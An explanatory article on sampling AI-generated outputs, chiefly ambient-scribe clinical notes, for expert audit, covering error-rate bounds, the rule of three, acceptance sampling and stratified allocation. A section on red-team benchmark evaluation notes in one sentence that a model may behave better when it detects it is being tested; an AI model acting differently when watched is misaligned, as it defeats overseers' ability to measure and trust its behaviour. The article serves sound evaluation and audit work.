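# Sampling AI-Generated Output for Expert Review in High-Stakes Use

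## What is an audit sample, and what is it meant to find out?

An audit sample is a set of outputs that an organisation draws from everything its AI system has produced and gives to experts for review. The aim is to learn about all the outputs, including the many that no expert will read. Accountants and factory inspectors have long used this method. Hospitals, law firms, banks and public agencies now apply it to generative AI (software that produces text or other material on request) because the volume of output is so large. At one health system, ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the visit note, documented more than 2.5 million encounters in a single year (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026, *From authoring to editing*). Few hospitals could spare enough clinicians to read that many notes a second time.

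An output is one item that a reviewer can judge as a unit, such as a note, a letter, an answer or a renewal decision. A severe error is one that could seriously harm a person's health, rights or finances if nobody corrected it.

In an invented example, a hospital group produces 50,000 AI-drafted visit notes a month, and 50 of them, or 1 in 1,000, contain a severe error. The group can tell in advance that 5,000 of the notes are high-risk. Of the 50 notes with severe errors, 40 are among these 5,000 and 10 are among the other 45,000. The example leaves out clinicians' edits. The group does not know how many errors there are or where they are, and has to find out by review.

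### Why the check before signing gives no error rate

The clinician who saw the patient already reads, corrects and signs each of these notes, much as a lawyer reads a drafted letter before it goes out. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official documents on AI scribes, found that guidance treats this check as the central safeguard, although the documents differ on whether it is a matter of authorship, record quality or professional discipline. Raka and colleagues argue that the safeguard works only if the reviewer is competent at the task and actually does the review. In their reading, the published evidence covers neither condition.

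Even a conscientious check would not yield an error rate. If a clinician misses a wrong dose and signs, the record contains an unaltered sentence and a signature, just as it would if the dose had been right. Corrected errors may leave a trace in the edit history, but they are mixed with changes of style. The share of text that users change is therefore a poor substitute for an audit. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, point out that where a hospital has not specified who reviews what and when, a low edit rate may indicate good drafts, superficial review or automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes.

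Asking users does not fill this gap. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of general practitioners in the UK, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation, but these are only the errors they noticed. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 health professionals at a single Romanian hospital. The 56 who used generative AI for documentation at least weekly reported checking an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more reported checking less. Because they were reporting on their own diligence, the 70% figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

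The AI system's judgement also influences the user's. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing a suggested category. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and the task did not involve text, so the size of the effect does not carry over to visit notes, but the user's check is probably still weakest on the outputs where the AI system went wrong.

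In an audit, a second expert compares each sampled output with the recording, chart or case file and writes down a verdict, even when nothing is wrong. Because the verdicts include outputs with no errors, they can be used to calculate an error rate, which the signature alone cannot provide.

### Three aims that call for different samples

An organisation may review outputs to estimate an error rate, to detect changes in that rate, or to find and correct bad cases, and no single sample is best for all three.

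To estimate an error rate, reviewers have to read a representative sample, most of which will be unremarkable. In the invented hospital group, 1,000 notes drawn at random from all 50,000 contain one severe error on average. If the purpose is to protect patients, reviewers do better to read 1,000 high-risk notes, which contain eight severe errors on average. But eight in 1,000 is eight times the rate for all notes, so a manager who reported it as the group's overall rate would mislead the board.

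*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, 2026) treats the search for bad cases as a mathematical problem. For each decision, the AI system supplies a proposal and a confidence score, and an algorithm either accepts the proposal or calls in an expert. The goal is to call experts as seldom as possible while keeping the fraction of AI errors that go unaudited below a preset limit. The audited decisions need not resemble the rest, and if the method works well, they will look much worse.

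To notice a change in the error rate, an organisation mainly needs to pick and review notes the same way every month. A reviewer who always misses a third of the severe errors will report too low a rate, but if the true rate doubles, the reported rate will double too, given enough reviewed notes. A new definition of "severe" or a new rule for picking notes can make the reported rate jump even when the AI system has not changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people still understand research that AI systems carry out, lets auditors pick items by automated risk signals, at random or by a mixture. But it recommends choosing a portion at random, or by a design that covers all organisational units, because trends mean little otherwise. Wang and Wang likewise recommend both random and risk-targeted audits for hospitals.

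### The unit of review

The same errors can look trivial or alarming depending on the unit used to calculate the error rate. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with GPT-4, now an old model, that the team used to improve its own product. Doctors checked 450 notes written from consultation transcripts. Of the 12,999 sentences in these notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, meaning a statement that the transcript did not support. Since a note had about 29 sentences, there were more than four hallucinated sentences for every ten notes. The doctors rated 84 of the 191 as major, meaning that they could change diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. These made up 0.65% of sentences, but would affect as many as 19% of notes if each was in a different note.

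Omitted sentences don't appear in the note, so Asgari and colleagues measured omissions against the transcript instead. They counted 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. Comparing this with the 1.47% hallucination rate suggests that omissions were a little more than twice as common as hallucinations, but the two rates have different denominators, and the number of omissions was nine times the number of hallucinations.

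The unit of counting also changes the rate in chat services. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe users rather than model errors, but an error rate would shift with the unit in the same way.

The unit should usually be whatever somebody acts on. In a hospital that is the whole note, because a colleague relies on all of it to treat the patient. For a chatbot it is often the conversation, since bad advice can build up over several messages. Small units also make the sample look larger than it is. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a measurement pipeline for audits of generative AI, warns that test cases from the same template may not be independent, so the nominal sample size overstates the information in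 the sample. Likewise, thirty sentences from a note about one garbled consultation are not thirty separate pieces of evidence. In the invented hospital group, the unit is the whole note, and a note with two severe errors counts once.

### The sampling frame and what falls out of it

The sampling frame is the list of outputs from which the organisation draws its sample. An output missing from the list has no chance of review, however careful the sampling is.

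Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, drew 100 visits at random from 202,059 eligible ones at a San Francisco hospital. They had first excluded patients who were later admitted, notes without the usual sections, and notes of 3,500 tokens (word fragments) or more, which were too long for one of the two models tested. Their finding that 47% of GPT-4's summaries omitted relevant information therefore applies only to shorter notes about patients who went home. One might expect more problems with long notes and with patients ill enough to be admitted.

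In daily operation, a sampling frame can miss discarded drafts and unlogged sessions. Wang and Wang describe a five-week pilot in which clinicians used AI drafts for only 20% of their replies to messages. A frame that lists sent replies leaves out the drafts that clinicians discarded, and if they discarded the bad ones, the AI system looks better than it is. Unlogged sessions are harder to deal with. Stoiacovici and colleagues studied publicly available consumer tools, and 89% of the regular users they surveyed used ChatGPT. When staff paste in text from a private account, the audit misses it because the hospital has no list of those sessions to sample from. The frame can also include notes that AI did not generate. In one trial that Wang and Wang summarise, AI had generated 37.9% of 71,487 notes. Unless the record marks which ones, reviewers will spend much of their time on notes that people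 wrote themselves.

Wang and Wang advise hospitals to fix the denominator before launch and to record ineligible cases, downtime and voluntary non-use separately. It is also worth comparing the length of the list with the number of drafts the AI system generated. Any difference needs an explanation before anyone quotes a rate.

### The draft or the edited version

A reviewer can read either the AI system's original draft or the version that the user signed, and the results may be very different. *For the record*, a narrative review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% before human review to 7.8% after it. Those notes came from speech recognition, and a current scribe may have quite different rates.

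The draft is the right version to review when judging the AI system, for instance when a hospital compares vendors or wants to know whether an update made the system worse. The signed version is the right one for finding out what reaches patients, but an error in it may be the clinician's own, and reviewers need the draft to tell whose it was. Where the hospital stores both versions, reviewers can read both for the same sampled notes and see what share of the severe errors the clinicians removed. The errors that remain may differ from those that clinicians catch. *For the record* points out that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to recognise that something is absent.

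### Random, volunteered and hand-picked samples

In probability sampling, a chance mechanism selects the outputs, and every output in the frame has a known inclusion probability above zero. In the simplest form, this probability is the same for all outputs. A random sample of 1,000 from the hospital group's 50,000 notes gives each note a 1 in 50 chance of selection, regardless of how tidy it is or how its author feels about the AI system.

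Many reviews do not work like this. In some, users send in notes from their own visits, as in a pilot at UC Davis. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that the way physicians joined and responded could have biased the pilot's results. In other reviews, a manager picks a few examples that seem typical. In both cases, a note's chance of entering the sample depends on things that may well be associated with errors, such as a rushed clinic or a complicated patient, and nobody can calculate by how much. Suppose that clinicians in the invented hospital group volunteer 1,000 notes and, without any bad intent, choose them all from the 45,000 that are not high-risk. If their choice is otherwise haphazard, the sample will contain no severe errors about 80% of the time.

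More volunteers would not fix this. *ASSERT* says of automated audits that a claim about another population, such as real deployment traffic, needs an argument connecting the audit to that population, and that a larger sample does not supply one. Deliberately difficult test sets have the same limitation. OpenAI states that error rates on its hard-case evaluations are not representative of average traffic. Such collections are still useful for learning what kinds of error occur and for finding cases to correct, but they do not support a claim about all outputs.

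A random sample can also be compromised after it is drawn. If a reviewer replaces a note whose recording is missing with an easier one, or a manager stops the review after a run of clean notes, the probability of selecting each note is no longer known. The guarantees in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), a mathematical treatment of audits of search and filtering systems, hold only if the design is fixed before anyone sees the audit results.

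### What a random sample of 1,000 notes contains

Even when an organisation does everything right, chance affects what its audit finds. In a random sample of 1,000 from the invented group's 50,000 notes, each of the 50 notes with a severe error has a 49 in 50 chance of being left out. The chance that the sample misses all 50 is roughly (49/50)⁵⁰, or about 36%. The sample has about a 37% chance of including exactly one of them and about a 26% chance of including two or more. Three hospital groups with identical notes and flawless reviewers could therefore report zero, one and two severe errors.

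Changes are just as hard to detect with a sample this size. If the number of severe errors doubled to 100 in a month, a sample of 1,000 would still contain one or none of them about 40% of the time.

A sample with no severe errors doesn't prove that the system makes none, so "we found none" is incomplete without an upper bound on the error rate. The upper bound is the highest rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence, usually 95%. At 95% confidence, if the true rate were above the bound, a sample with so few severe errors would turn up less than one time in twenty. The bound is one-sided because the organisation mainly wants to know how high the error rate could be. It is never zero unless reviewers have read every output, and for rare errors it depends mostly on how many outputs they have read.

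## How many outputs must be reviewed to bound the rate of a rare severe error?

Suppose an organisation wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its outputs contain a severe error, by having reviewers read a random sample and find none. A short calculation gives the number of outputs they must read.

Let p be the true rate of severe errors and n the number of outputs in the sample. A single output drawn at random has no severe error with probability 1 − p, so the whole sample is clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as n grows. Once it is 5% or less, a clean sample would be a surprise if the true rate were p, and the organisation can rule out p at 95% confidence:

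(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the sample size. The inequality turns round because ln(1 − p) is negative:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 0.1%, −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005 is 2,994.2, so reviewers must read 2,995 outputs and find nothing.

| Rate to rule out | Reviews needed if none finds a severe error | Severe errors this rate would mean in 50,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 500 |
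| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5 |

A limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many reviews. In the invented hospital group, 2,995 reviews would cover 6% of a month's notes and 29,956 would cover 60%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists the same three sample sizes for safety tests of AI models and adds that 99% confidence at the 0.1% limit requires 4,603 trials without a failure instead of 2,995. All these figures assume that reviewers notice every severe error they read.

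The same calculation applies to drug trials. Onakpoya (2017) explains in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* that if a medicine causes a serious reaction in 1 in 1,000 patients, a trial needs 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Most medicines are studied in far fewer people before they reach the market, which is why regulators keep watching for side effects afterwards. A hospital that tries an AI scribe on a few hundred notes before buying it could likewise miss rare severe errors, so it has the same reason to keep checking afterwards.

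### The rule of three

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so the formula reduces to n ≈ 3/p. If n reviewed outputs contain no severe errors, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n. The rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean reviews, or 0.3% after 1,000.

The best-known statement of this "rule of three" is in a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". The rule may be older. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown.

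In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or death, yet the upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare keyhole surgery the method of choice based on a single study.

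The textbook confidence interval is uninformative when reviewers find no errors. It extends a multiple of the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), on either side of the observed error rate, p̂. With no errors, both p̂ and the standard error are zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), clinical studies that saw no adverse events commonly gave no interval.

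When a sample of n outputs contains no severe errors, some software gives an upper bound of 3.7/n on the error rate instead of the expected 3/n. It is calculating a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. The lower end is already zero for such a sample, so it is better to use a one-sided bound, which puts the full 5% at the upper end.

### A bound is not an estimate

People easily mistake the upper bound for the likely rate. Eypasch and colleagues warn that a small series of operations has a higher bound than a large one because it is small, not because the operation was more dangerous. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how companies following regulatory guidance use the rule of three to assign a frequency to a side effect that never occurred in the trials, which can make the side effect look more common on the label than it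 is. A hospital that ranked its departments by upper bound would make a similar mistake, since the departments with the fewest reviews would rank worst.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a figure closer to the likely rate when a sample of n items has no errors. In one of their examples, two of about 500 feeding tubes at a hospital had led to complications, a rate of 0.4%. The hospital then had a consultant check an X-ray before each tube was used, and the next 125 tubes caused no known complications. The rule of three puts the new rate at no more than 2.4%, which does not show any improvement. Their formula gives 0.32%, which they take as a sign that the risk has fallen.

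That conclusion is too generous. If the X-ray check had changed nothing and the rate were still 0.4%, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing 125 tubes in a row without trouble. A formula that infers a lower rate from a result this likely to occur by chance can be used for rough planning, but an organisation should not use it to claim that an AI system has improved.

Another common shortcut, when n reviewed outputs contain no errors, is to assume that the next one will contain an error, which gives a rate of 1/(n + 1). Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, calculates that this rate is an upper bound with only 63% confidence.

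### When reviewers find severe errors

The rule of three covers clean samples only. When reviewers find k severe errors, the upper bound is the rate at which a sample of n would contain k or fewer with a probability of exactly 5%. For one error, this means adding the chance of finding none to the chance of finding one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The equation has no simple solution, but Excel can solve it. For 95% confidence, Scholz gives the command BETAINV(0.95, k + 1, n − k). With 12 errors in 1,600 trials, the result is an upper bound of 1.21%, compared with an observed rate of 0.75%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, introduced in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution (the probabilities of each possible number of errors in n independent draws) without approximating it.

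For rare errors, simply replacing the 3 in the rule of three with another number gives a close enough approximation. The last two columns show the results for a sample of 1,000 from the invented hospital group's 50,000 notes.

| Severe errors found | Divide this number by n | Upper bound after 1,000 reviews | Notes with a severe error, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.30% | up to 150 |
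| 1 | 4.7 | 0.47% | up to 237 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.63% | up to 314 |

If the true rate of severe errors were 0.1%, three groups that found zero, one and two such errors would have upper bounds between 0.3% and 0.6%. All three bounds would be correct, but they would be of little use to a board that had set a limit of 0.1%.

The exact method gives a bound that is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of samples, and often in more, so the bound tends to be a little higher than necessary. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals because of this guarantee, and treats the extra width as a drawback that users should weigh. Scholz, who writes about accidents and dangerous defects, prefers to accept the extra width. That seems right for severe errors in medical or legal work, especially since the alternatives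 are least reliable when there are few errors to count.

### What a strict rule costs

A hospital might decide to keep an AI system only if 2,995 reviews find no severe error. A system with a true rate at the 0.1% limit would pass 5% of the time, as intended. But a system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail about 78% of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit would still fail about a quarter of the time.

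A system with half the permitted rate of severe errors still averages 1.5 of them in 2,995 reviewed notes, so whether a sample contains none depends on chance. To distinguish this system from one at the limit, the hospital has to allow some errors in the sample and review more notes.

| Severe errors allowed | Reviews needed for a 0.1% limit | Chance that a system at 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
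| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |
| 12 | about 19,400 | 82% |

In every row, a system whose severe-error rate is exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, so patients get the same protection. The extra reviews make good systems less likely to be rejected. Whether that justifies more than six times the work depends on what happens after a failed test. The strict test may be enough if a failure only leads to a closer look. But if a failure means switching the system off, and the test rejects most systems with error rates at half the limit, managers will soon argue that some errors were not really severe.

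A hospital can start with the smaller sample and extend it if one error turns up, but it has to choose both sample sizes in advance so that the total risk of passing a system at the limit stays at 5%. Suppose it reads 2,995 notes, finds one error and continues to 4,740 without finding another. It has met the condition in the second row, but the system has had two chances to pass. Under this procedure, a system with an error rate at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

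Quality engineers call this approach acceptance sampling. They use a sample to decide whether a batch passes, without needing an accurate estimate of the error rate. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues recommend it for checking the labels that people attach to training data. They found that it can cut the sample size by up to 50% compared with estimating the error rate, with the same guarantees. They also observe that teams mostly choose the size of such checks without justification.

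### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

The upper bound on the error rate depends on the number of outputs reviewed, and hardly at all on the percentage. Teams often set a percentage instead, such as "review 5% of everything", which sounds fair because each department does its share.

A clinic that produces 1,000 notes reviews 50 of them under this rule. If all 50 are clean, the upper bound on its severe error rate is 5.8%, which allows up to 58 severe errors in the 1,000 notes. A hospital group that produces 50,000 notes reviews 2,500, and if all of those are clean, its upper bound is 0.12%. The clinic's bound is almost 50 times as high under the same rule.

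As volume grows, the percentage rule requires more reviews than necessary. If the hospital group doubles its use of the AI system, the rule doubles the reviewers' work, even though 2,500 reviews would still support the same bound. It makes more sense to choose the error rate to rule out and the set of outputs it applies to, then calculate the number of reviews from those. Fifty clinics with 1,000 notes each could review 50 apiece and together support a claim about the whole group, but each clinic would learn little about its own error rate. If a board wants assurance about every clinic, it needs a full-size sample from each. Where one month's reviews are too few, pooling several months can help, provided the system has not changed.

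### Small batches

Batch size matters when the sample is a large part of the batch. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes an infinite batch, but in a finite one, each clean note that reviewers read leaves fewer notes that could contain the errors.

In a batch of 1,000 notes, a limit of 1% means 10 notes with a severe error. The first note reviewed has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being clean. If the first was clean, the second has a 989 in 999 chance, and so on. The product of these fractions falls below 5% after 258 notes, so 258 reviews are enough instead of 299. This calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Scholz also covers its bounds and warns that Excel has no convenient command for them, though the free statistics program R can compute them.

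For the invented hospital group's 50,000 notes in a month, the correction reduces the number of reviews needed to rule out a severe error rate of 0.1% from 2,995 to about 2,910. For a rate of 0.01%, it reduces the number from 29,956 to about 22,500, which is still nearly half of all the notes.

In a small batch, showing that the severe error rate is below a strict limit can require reviewing almost everything. At a rate of 0.1%, only one note in a batch of 1,000 contains a severe error, and reviewers must read 950 notes to have a 95% chance of finding it.

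The correction applies only to claims about that particular batch. A hospital that has checked every note from May knows the error rate for May. If it wants to predict the error rate for June, the uncorrected numbers apply, because the May notes are only a sample of what the AI system produces.

### Notes that go wrong together

Both calculations assume that reviewers draw notes one by one from the whole list. In practice, it is often easier to choose some clinicians and read several notes from each. Notes from the same clinician tend to resemble each other, because the same accent, microphone and kind of patient can cause errors repeatedly. The twentieth note from one clinician therefore adds less information than the first note from another.

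Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of notes per clinician, and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike those notes are. When ρ = 0, notes from one clinician are no more alike than notes from different clinicians, and when ρ = 1, a clinician's notes are either all good or all bad, so reviewing more than one per clinician adds no information. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

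Even a weak correlation between notes from the same clinician can nearly halve the effective sample size. With 20 notes per clinician and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. If the invented hospital group reads 20 notes from each of 150 clinicians, its 3,000 reviews are equivalent to about 1,540 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate when no severe errors are found rises from 0.1% to almost 0.2%. With five notes from each of 600 clinicians, the design effect would be only 1.2.

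Kaur points out that the design effect is an approximation and that modelling the dependence directly is sounder. The usual choice is the beta-binomial model, which gives each clinician a separate error rate. At a true rate of 0.1%, independent notes would produce a clean sample of 3,000 about 5% of the time. For the 150 clinicians, the chance is about 12% under the beta-binomial model and about 21% under the design-effect shortcut. The shortcut therefore overstates the effect of clustering in this case, though assuming independence would understate it. Nobody can estimate ρ well from a handful of severe errors, so a cautious organisation will assume a value on the high side.

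If the hospital draws individual notes at random from the full list, clustering doesn't affect a claim about that month's notes. The chance of a clean sample then depends only on how many bad notes the list contains, not on who wrote them. Clustering matters again when the hospital generalises to future months, because 50 severe errors from one faulty template are effectively a single event that may or may not recur.

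### What test suites can show about rare catastrophic failures

The same arithmetic applies when developers test an AI model before release. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke harmful responses from the model. The simplest kind is a passive benchmark, in which the model answers a fixed list of prompts and a person or program counts the harmful responses. Kaur asks how much finding none should change anyone's confidence that the model is safe.

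The analysis compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model gives harmful responses at a worrying rate p. Under the second, it does so at an acceptable rate, which the worked figures set at half of p. A clean result on n prompts is somewhat more likely under the second hypothesis, so it shifts the odds towards safety. It multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

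For a rate of 0.1% and the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used suite, this comes to 0.77. Someone who at first thought the two hypotheses equally likely would still give the worrying one a 44% chance after a perfect score.

Kaur's formal result consists of two theorems that share a boundary. If a developer can run at most N independent trials and wants a clean result to cut the odds to a fraction τ of their previous value, the boundary is a rate of about −ln τ / (N/2). One theorem shows that some number of clean trials within that limit is enough for any rate above the boundary, and the other shows that no passive benchmark within the limit is enough for a rate below it, however varied its prompts. With 100,000 trials and a modest aim of halving the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000, or 1 in 72,000.

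The phrase "no affordable benchmark" depends on an assumed budget of 100,000 trials. A developer who could run and score a million independent trials would move the boundary to about 1 in 720,000. Expert review of real outputs costs much more per item. In the hypothetical hospital group, 1,000 reviews put the boundary near 1 in 720, so finding no severe errors would not halve the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000.

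The same approach can also be used to choose how much evidence to demand. In 2007, Scholz knew of no research on how to balance the risk of an accident against the risk that the bound on it is wrong. Kaur starts from how much harm a mistake would do. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, a clean result has to cut those odds to 1 to 100. That takes 915 trials for a rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. These numbers are about three times those in the table of clean reviews at the start of this section, because Kaur's method requires stronger evidence and accounts for how often an acceptable model would also have come out clean.

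Kaur compares eight published evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% limit, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. The largest contains 2,100. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would get a perfect score on AdvBench 59% of the time, and on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% between two models, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, far more than any of the eight suites contains.

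The audit counts prompts but does not measure how well each suite works. The harm rates are assumptions, taken from published estimates where these exist. Two of the suites do not test for harmful responses, since XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur acknowledges this but includes them because developers cite them to support the same claims. As the paper says, the mathematics is elementary and no newer than the rule of three.

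The results also depend on assumptions that real benchmarks may not meet. One is that the trials are independent, although many prompts are variations on a few templates. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. It reports that four of 328 test prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that drew a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the share of those that were harmful cannot be calculated.

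Another assumption is that the test prompts resemble real use. Kaur compared the prompts of AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar suite, with 9,089 questions that users had put to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' questions. This is expected of suites that imitate attackers, and Kaur found no public collection of real attacks large enough for comparison. Still, a clean score alone does not bound the error rate in real use. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

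Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which a team's attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team's whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it tries. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. A team that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones learns far less. To measure the 90% figure, developers would have to try the attack on a model they know is dangerous, and Kaur finds that almost none report such a figure.

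An audit sample drawn at random from real outputs reflects real use, which removes the largest gap in the benchmark argument, but the sample must be just as large. When an organisation suspects that a failure is too rare for any affordable test, Kaur recommends that it say so and name the other evidence it relies on, instead of reporting that it observed no harm.

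## When does dividing outputs into groups improve the estimate?

A simple random sample ignores anything the organisation already knows about its outputs. The invented hospital group knows which 5,000 of its 50,000 notes are high-risk, and stratified sampling makes use of that. Before drawing the sample, the group sorts its notes into strata so that each note belongs to exactly one. It then draws a separate random sample from each stratum, and reviewers work out an error rate for each. To get the overall rate, the group multiplies each stratum's rate by that stratum's share of all notes and adds the results:

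p̂ = Σ (N_h / N) × p̂_h

Here N is the number of notes, N_h is the number in stratum h, and p̂_h is the share of reviewed notes in that stratum that contain a severe error.

Suppose 10% of all notes are high-risk, and reviewers read 400 high-risk notes and 600 others. They find three severe errors in the high-risk group and none in the other, so the rates are 0.75% and 0%. Weighting each rate by its group's share of all notes gives an overall estimate of 0.1 × 0.75% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.075%. Dividing three errors by 1,000 reviews would give 0.3%, four times as much, because high-risk notes make up 40% of the sample.

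Neyman (1934) showed in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* that the stratified estimate is right on average for any choice of groups, as long as the sample includes some units from every group. Badly chosen groups only make the estimate less precise than it could have been.

### Useful groups

Grouping can make the estimate more precise if the hospital can assign every note to a group before the draw and error rates differ between groups. Task and specialty are obvious candidates, since a discharge summary has more room for serious mistakes than an appointment reminder. Patient language may matter because a scribe can mishear some languages more often than others. If the vendor updates the model mid-month, grouping by model version separates notes from the old and new versions. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) also lists difficulty, safety category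 and the setting in which people use the system. The hospital could also group notes by the model's stated confidence in its answer.

Combining several groupings soon produces too many strata. Five tasks, ten specialties and four languages make 200 strata, so a sample of 1,000 notes averages only five per stratum. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) describes a method for checking whether two database records refer to the same person or thing, in which reviewers read very small strata in full. Merging small strata with similar ones takes fewer reviews when nobody needs a separate result for each.

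### Dividing 1,000 reviews between two groups

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate because of chance. For a stratified sample, leaving aside the small correction for a finite batch, it is

√( Σ (N_h / N)² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h )

where n_h is the number of reviews in stratum h and p_h is its true error rate. In the invented example, p_h is 40/5,000 = 0.8% for high-risk notes and 10/45,000 = 0.022% for the others.

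A simple random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of √(0.001 × 0.999 / 1,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the rate being estimated.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the notes, so experts review 100 high-risk notes and 900 others. The standard error is √(0.1² × 0.008 × 0.992/100 + 0.9² × 0.000222 × 0.999778/900), or 0.0997 percentage points. The improvement is tiny because proportional allocation only removes the chance variation in how many high-risk notes enter the sample. Most of the uncertainty comes from whether the few bad notes within each stratum are drawn. The gain can be substantial when errors are common. If half the notes had an error rate of 20% and the other half 80%, proportional allocation would reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by 36%.

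Neyman allocation minimises the standard error for a fixed number of reviews. It makes n_h proportional to N_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)), so a stratum gets more reviews if it is large or if its outputs vary more. (A version that allows for cost gives fewer to strata where each review takes longer.) The calculation for the two groups is:

- high-risk notes: 5,000 × √(0.008 × 0.992) = 445
- other notes: 45,000 × √(0.000222 × 0.999778) = 671

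The high-risk group therefore gets 445/(445 + 671), or about 40% of the reviews. The table compares this with other ways to divide them.

| Allocation | High-risk notes reviewed | Other notes reviewed | Standard error (percentage points) | Severe errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 100 | about 900 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| Proportional | 100 | 900 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| Neyman | 400 | 600 | 0.071 | 3.3 |
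| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.072 | 4.1 |
| Heavily tilted | 900 | 100 | 0.137 | 7.2 |

With Neyman allocation, 1,000 reviews give an estimate as precise as about 2,000 reviews from a simple random sample. Reviewers also find an average of 3.3 severe errors instead of one (400 × 0.008 + 600 × 0.000222 = 3.3), and the chance of finding none falls from 36% to about 3%. The standard error is still 0.07 percentage points, which is large for a rate of 0.1%.

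The heavily tilted sample finds the most errors but gives a worse estimate than a simple random sample, because only 100 reviews represent 45,000 notes. Usually those reviews contain no severe error and the estimate is too low, but a single severe error would raise it by 0.9 percentage points.

### When the guessed rates are wrong

Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the audit is supposed to find. Neyman knew this, and warned that a wrong adjustment can give a worse estimate than proportional sampling. In a survey of Polish workers, he considered districts where 60% of people were workers and others where only 5% were. He argued against leaving out the 5% districts because, if there were enough of them, they could contain just as many workers as the others. The 45,000 notes that are not high-risk pose the same problem, since they contain a fifth of the severe errors.

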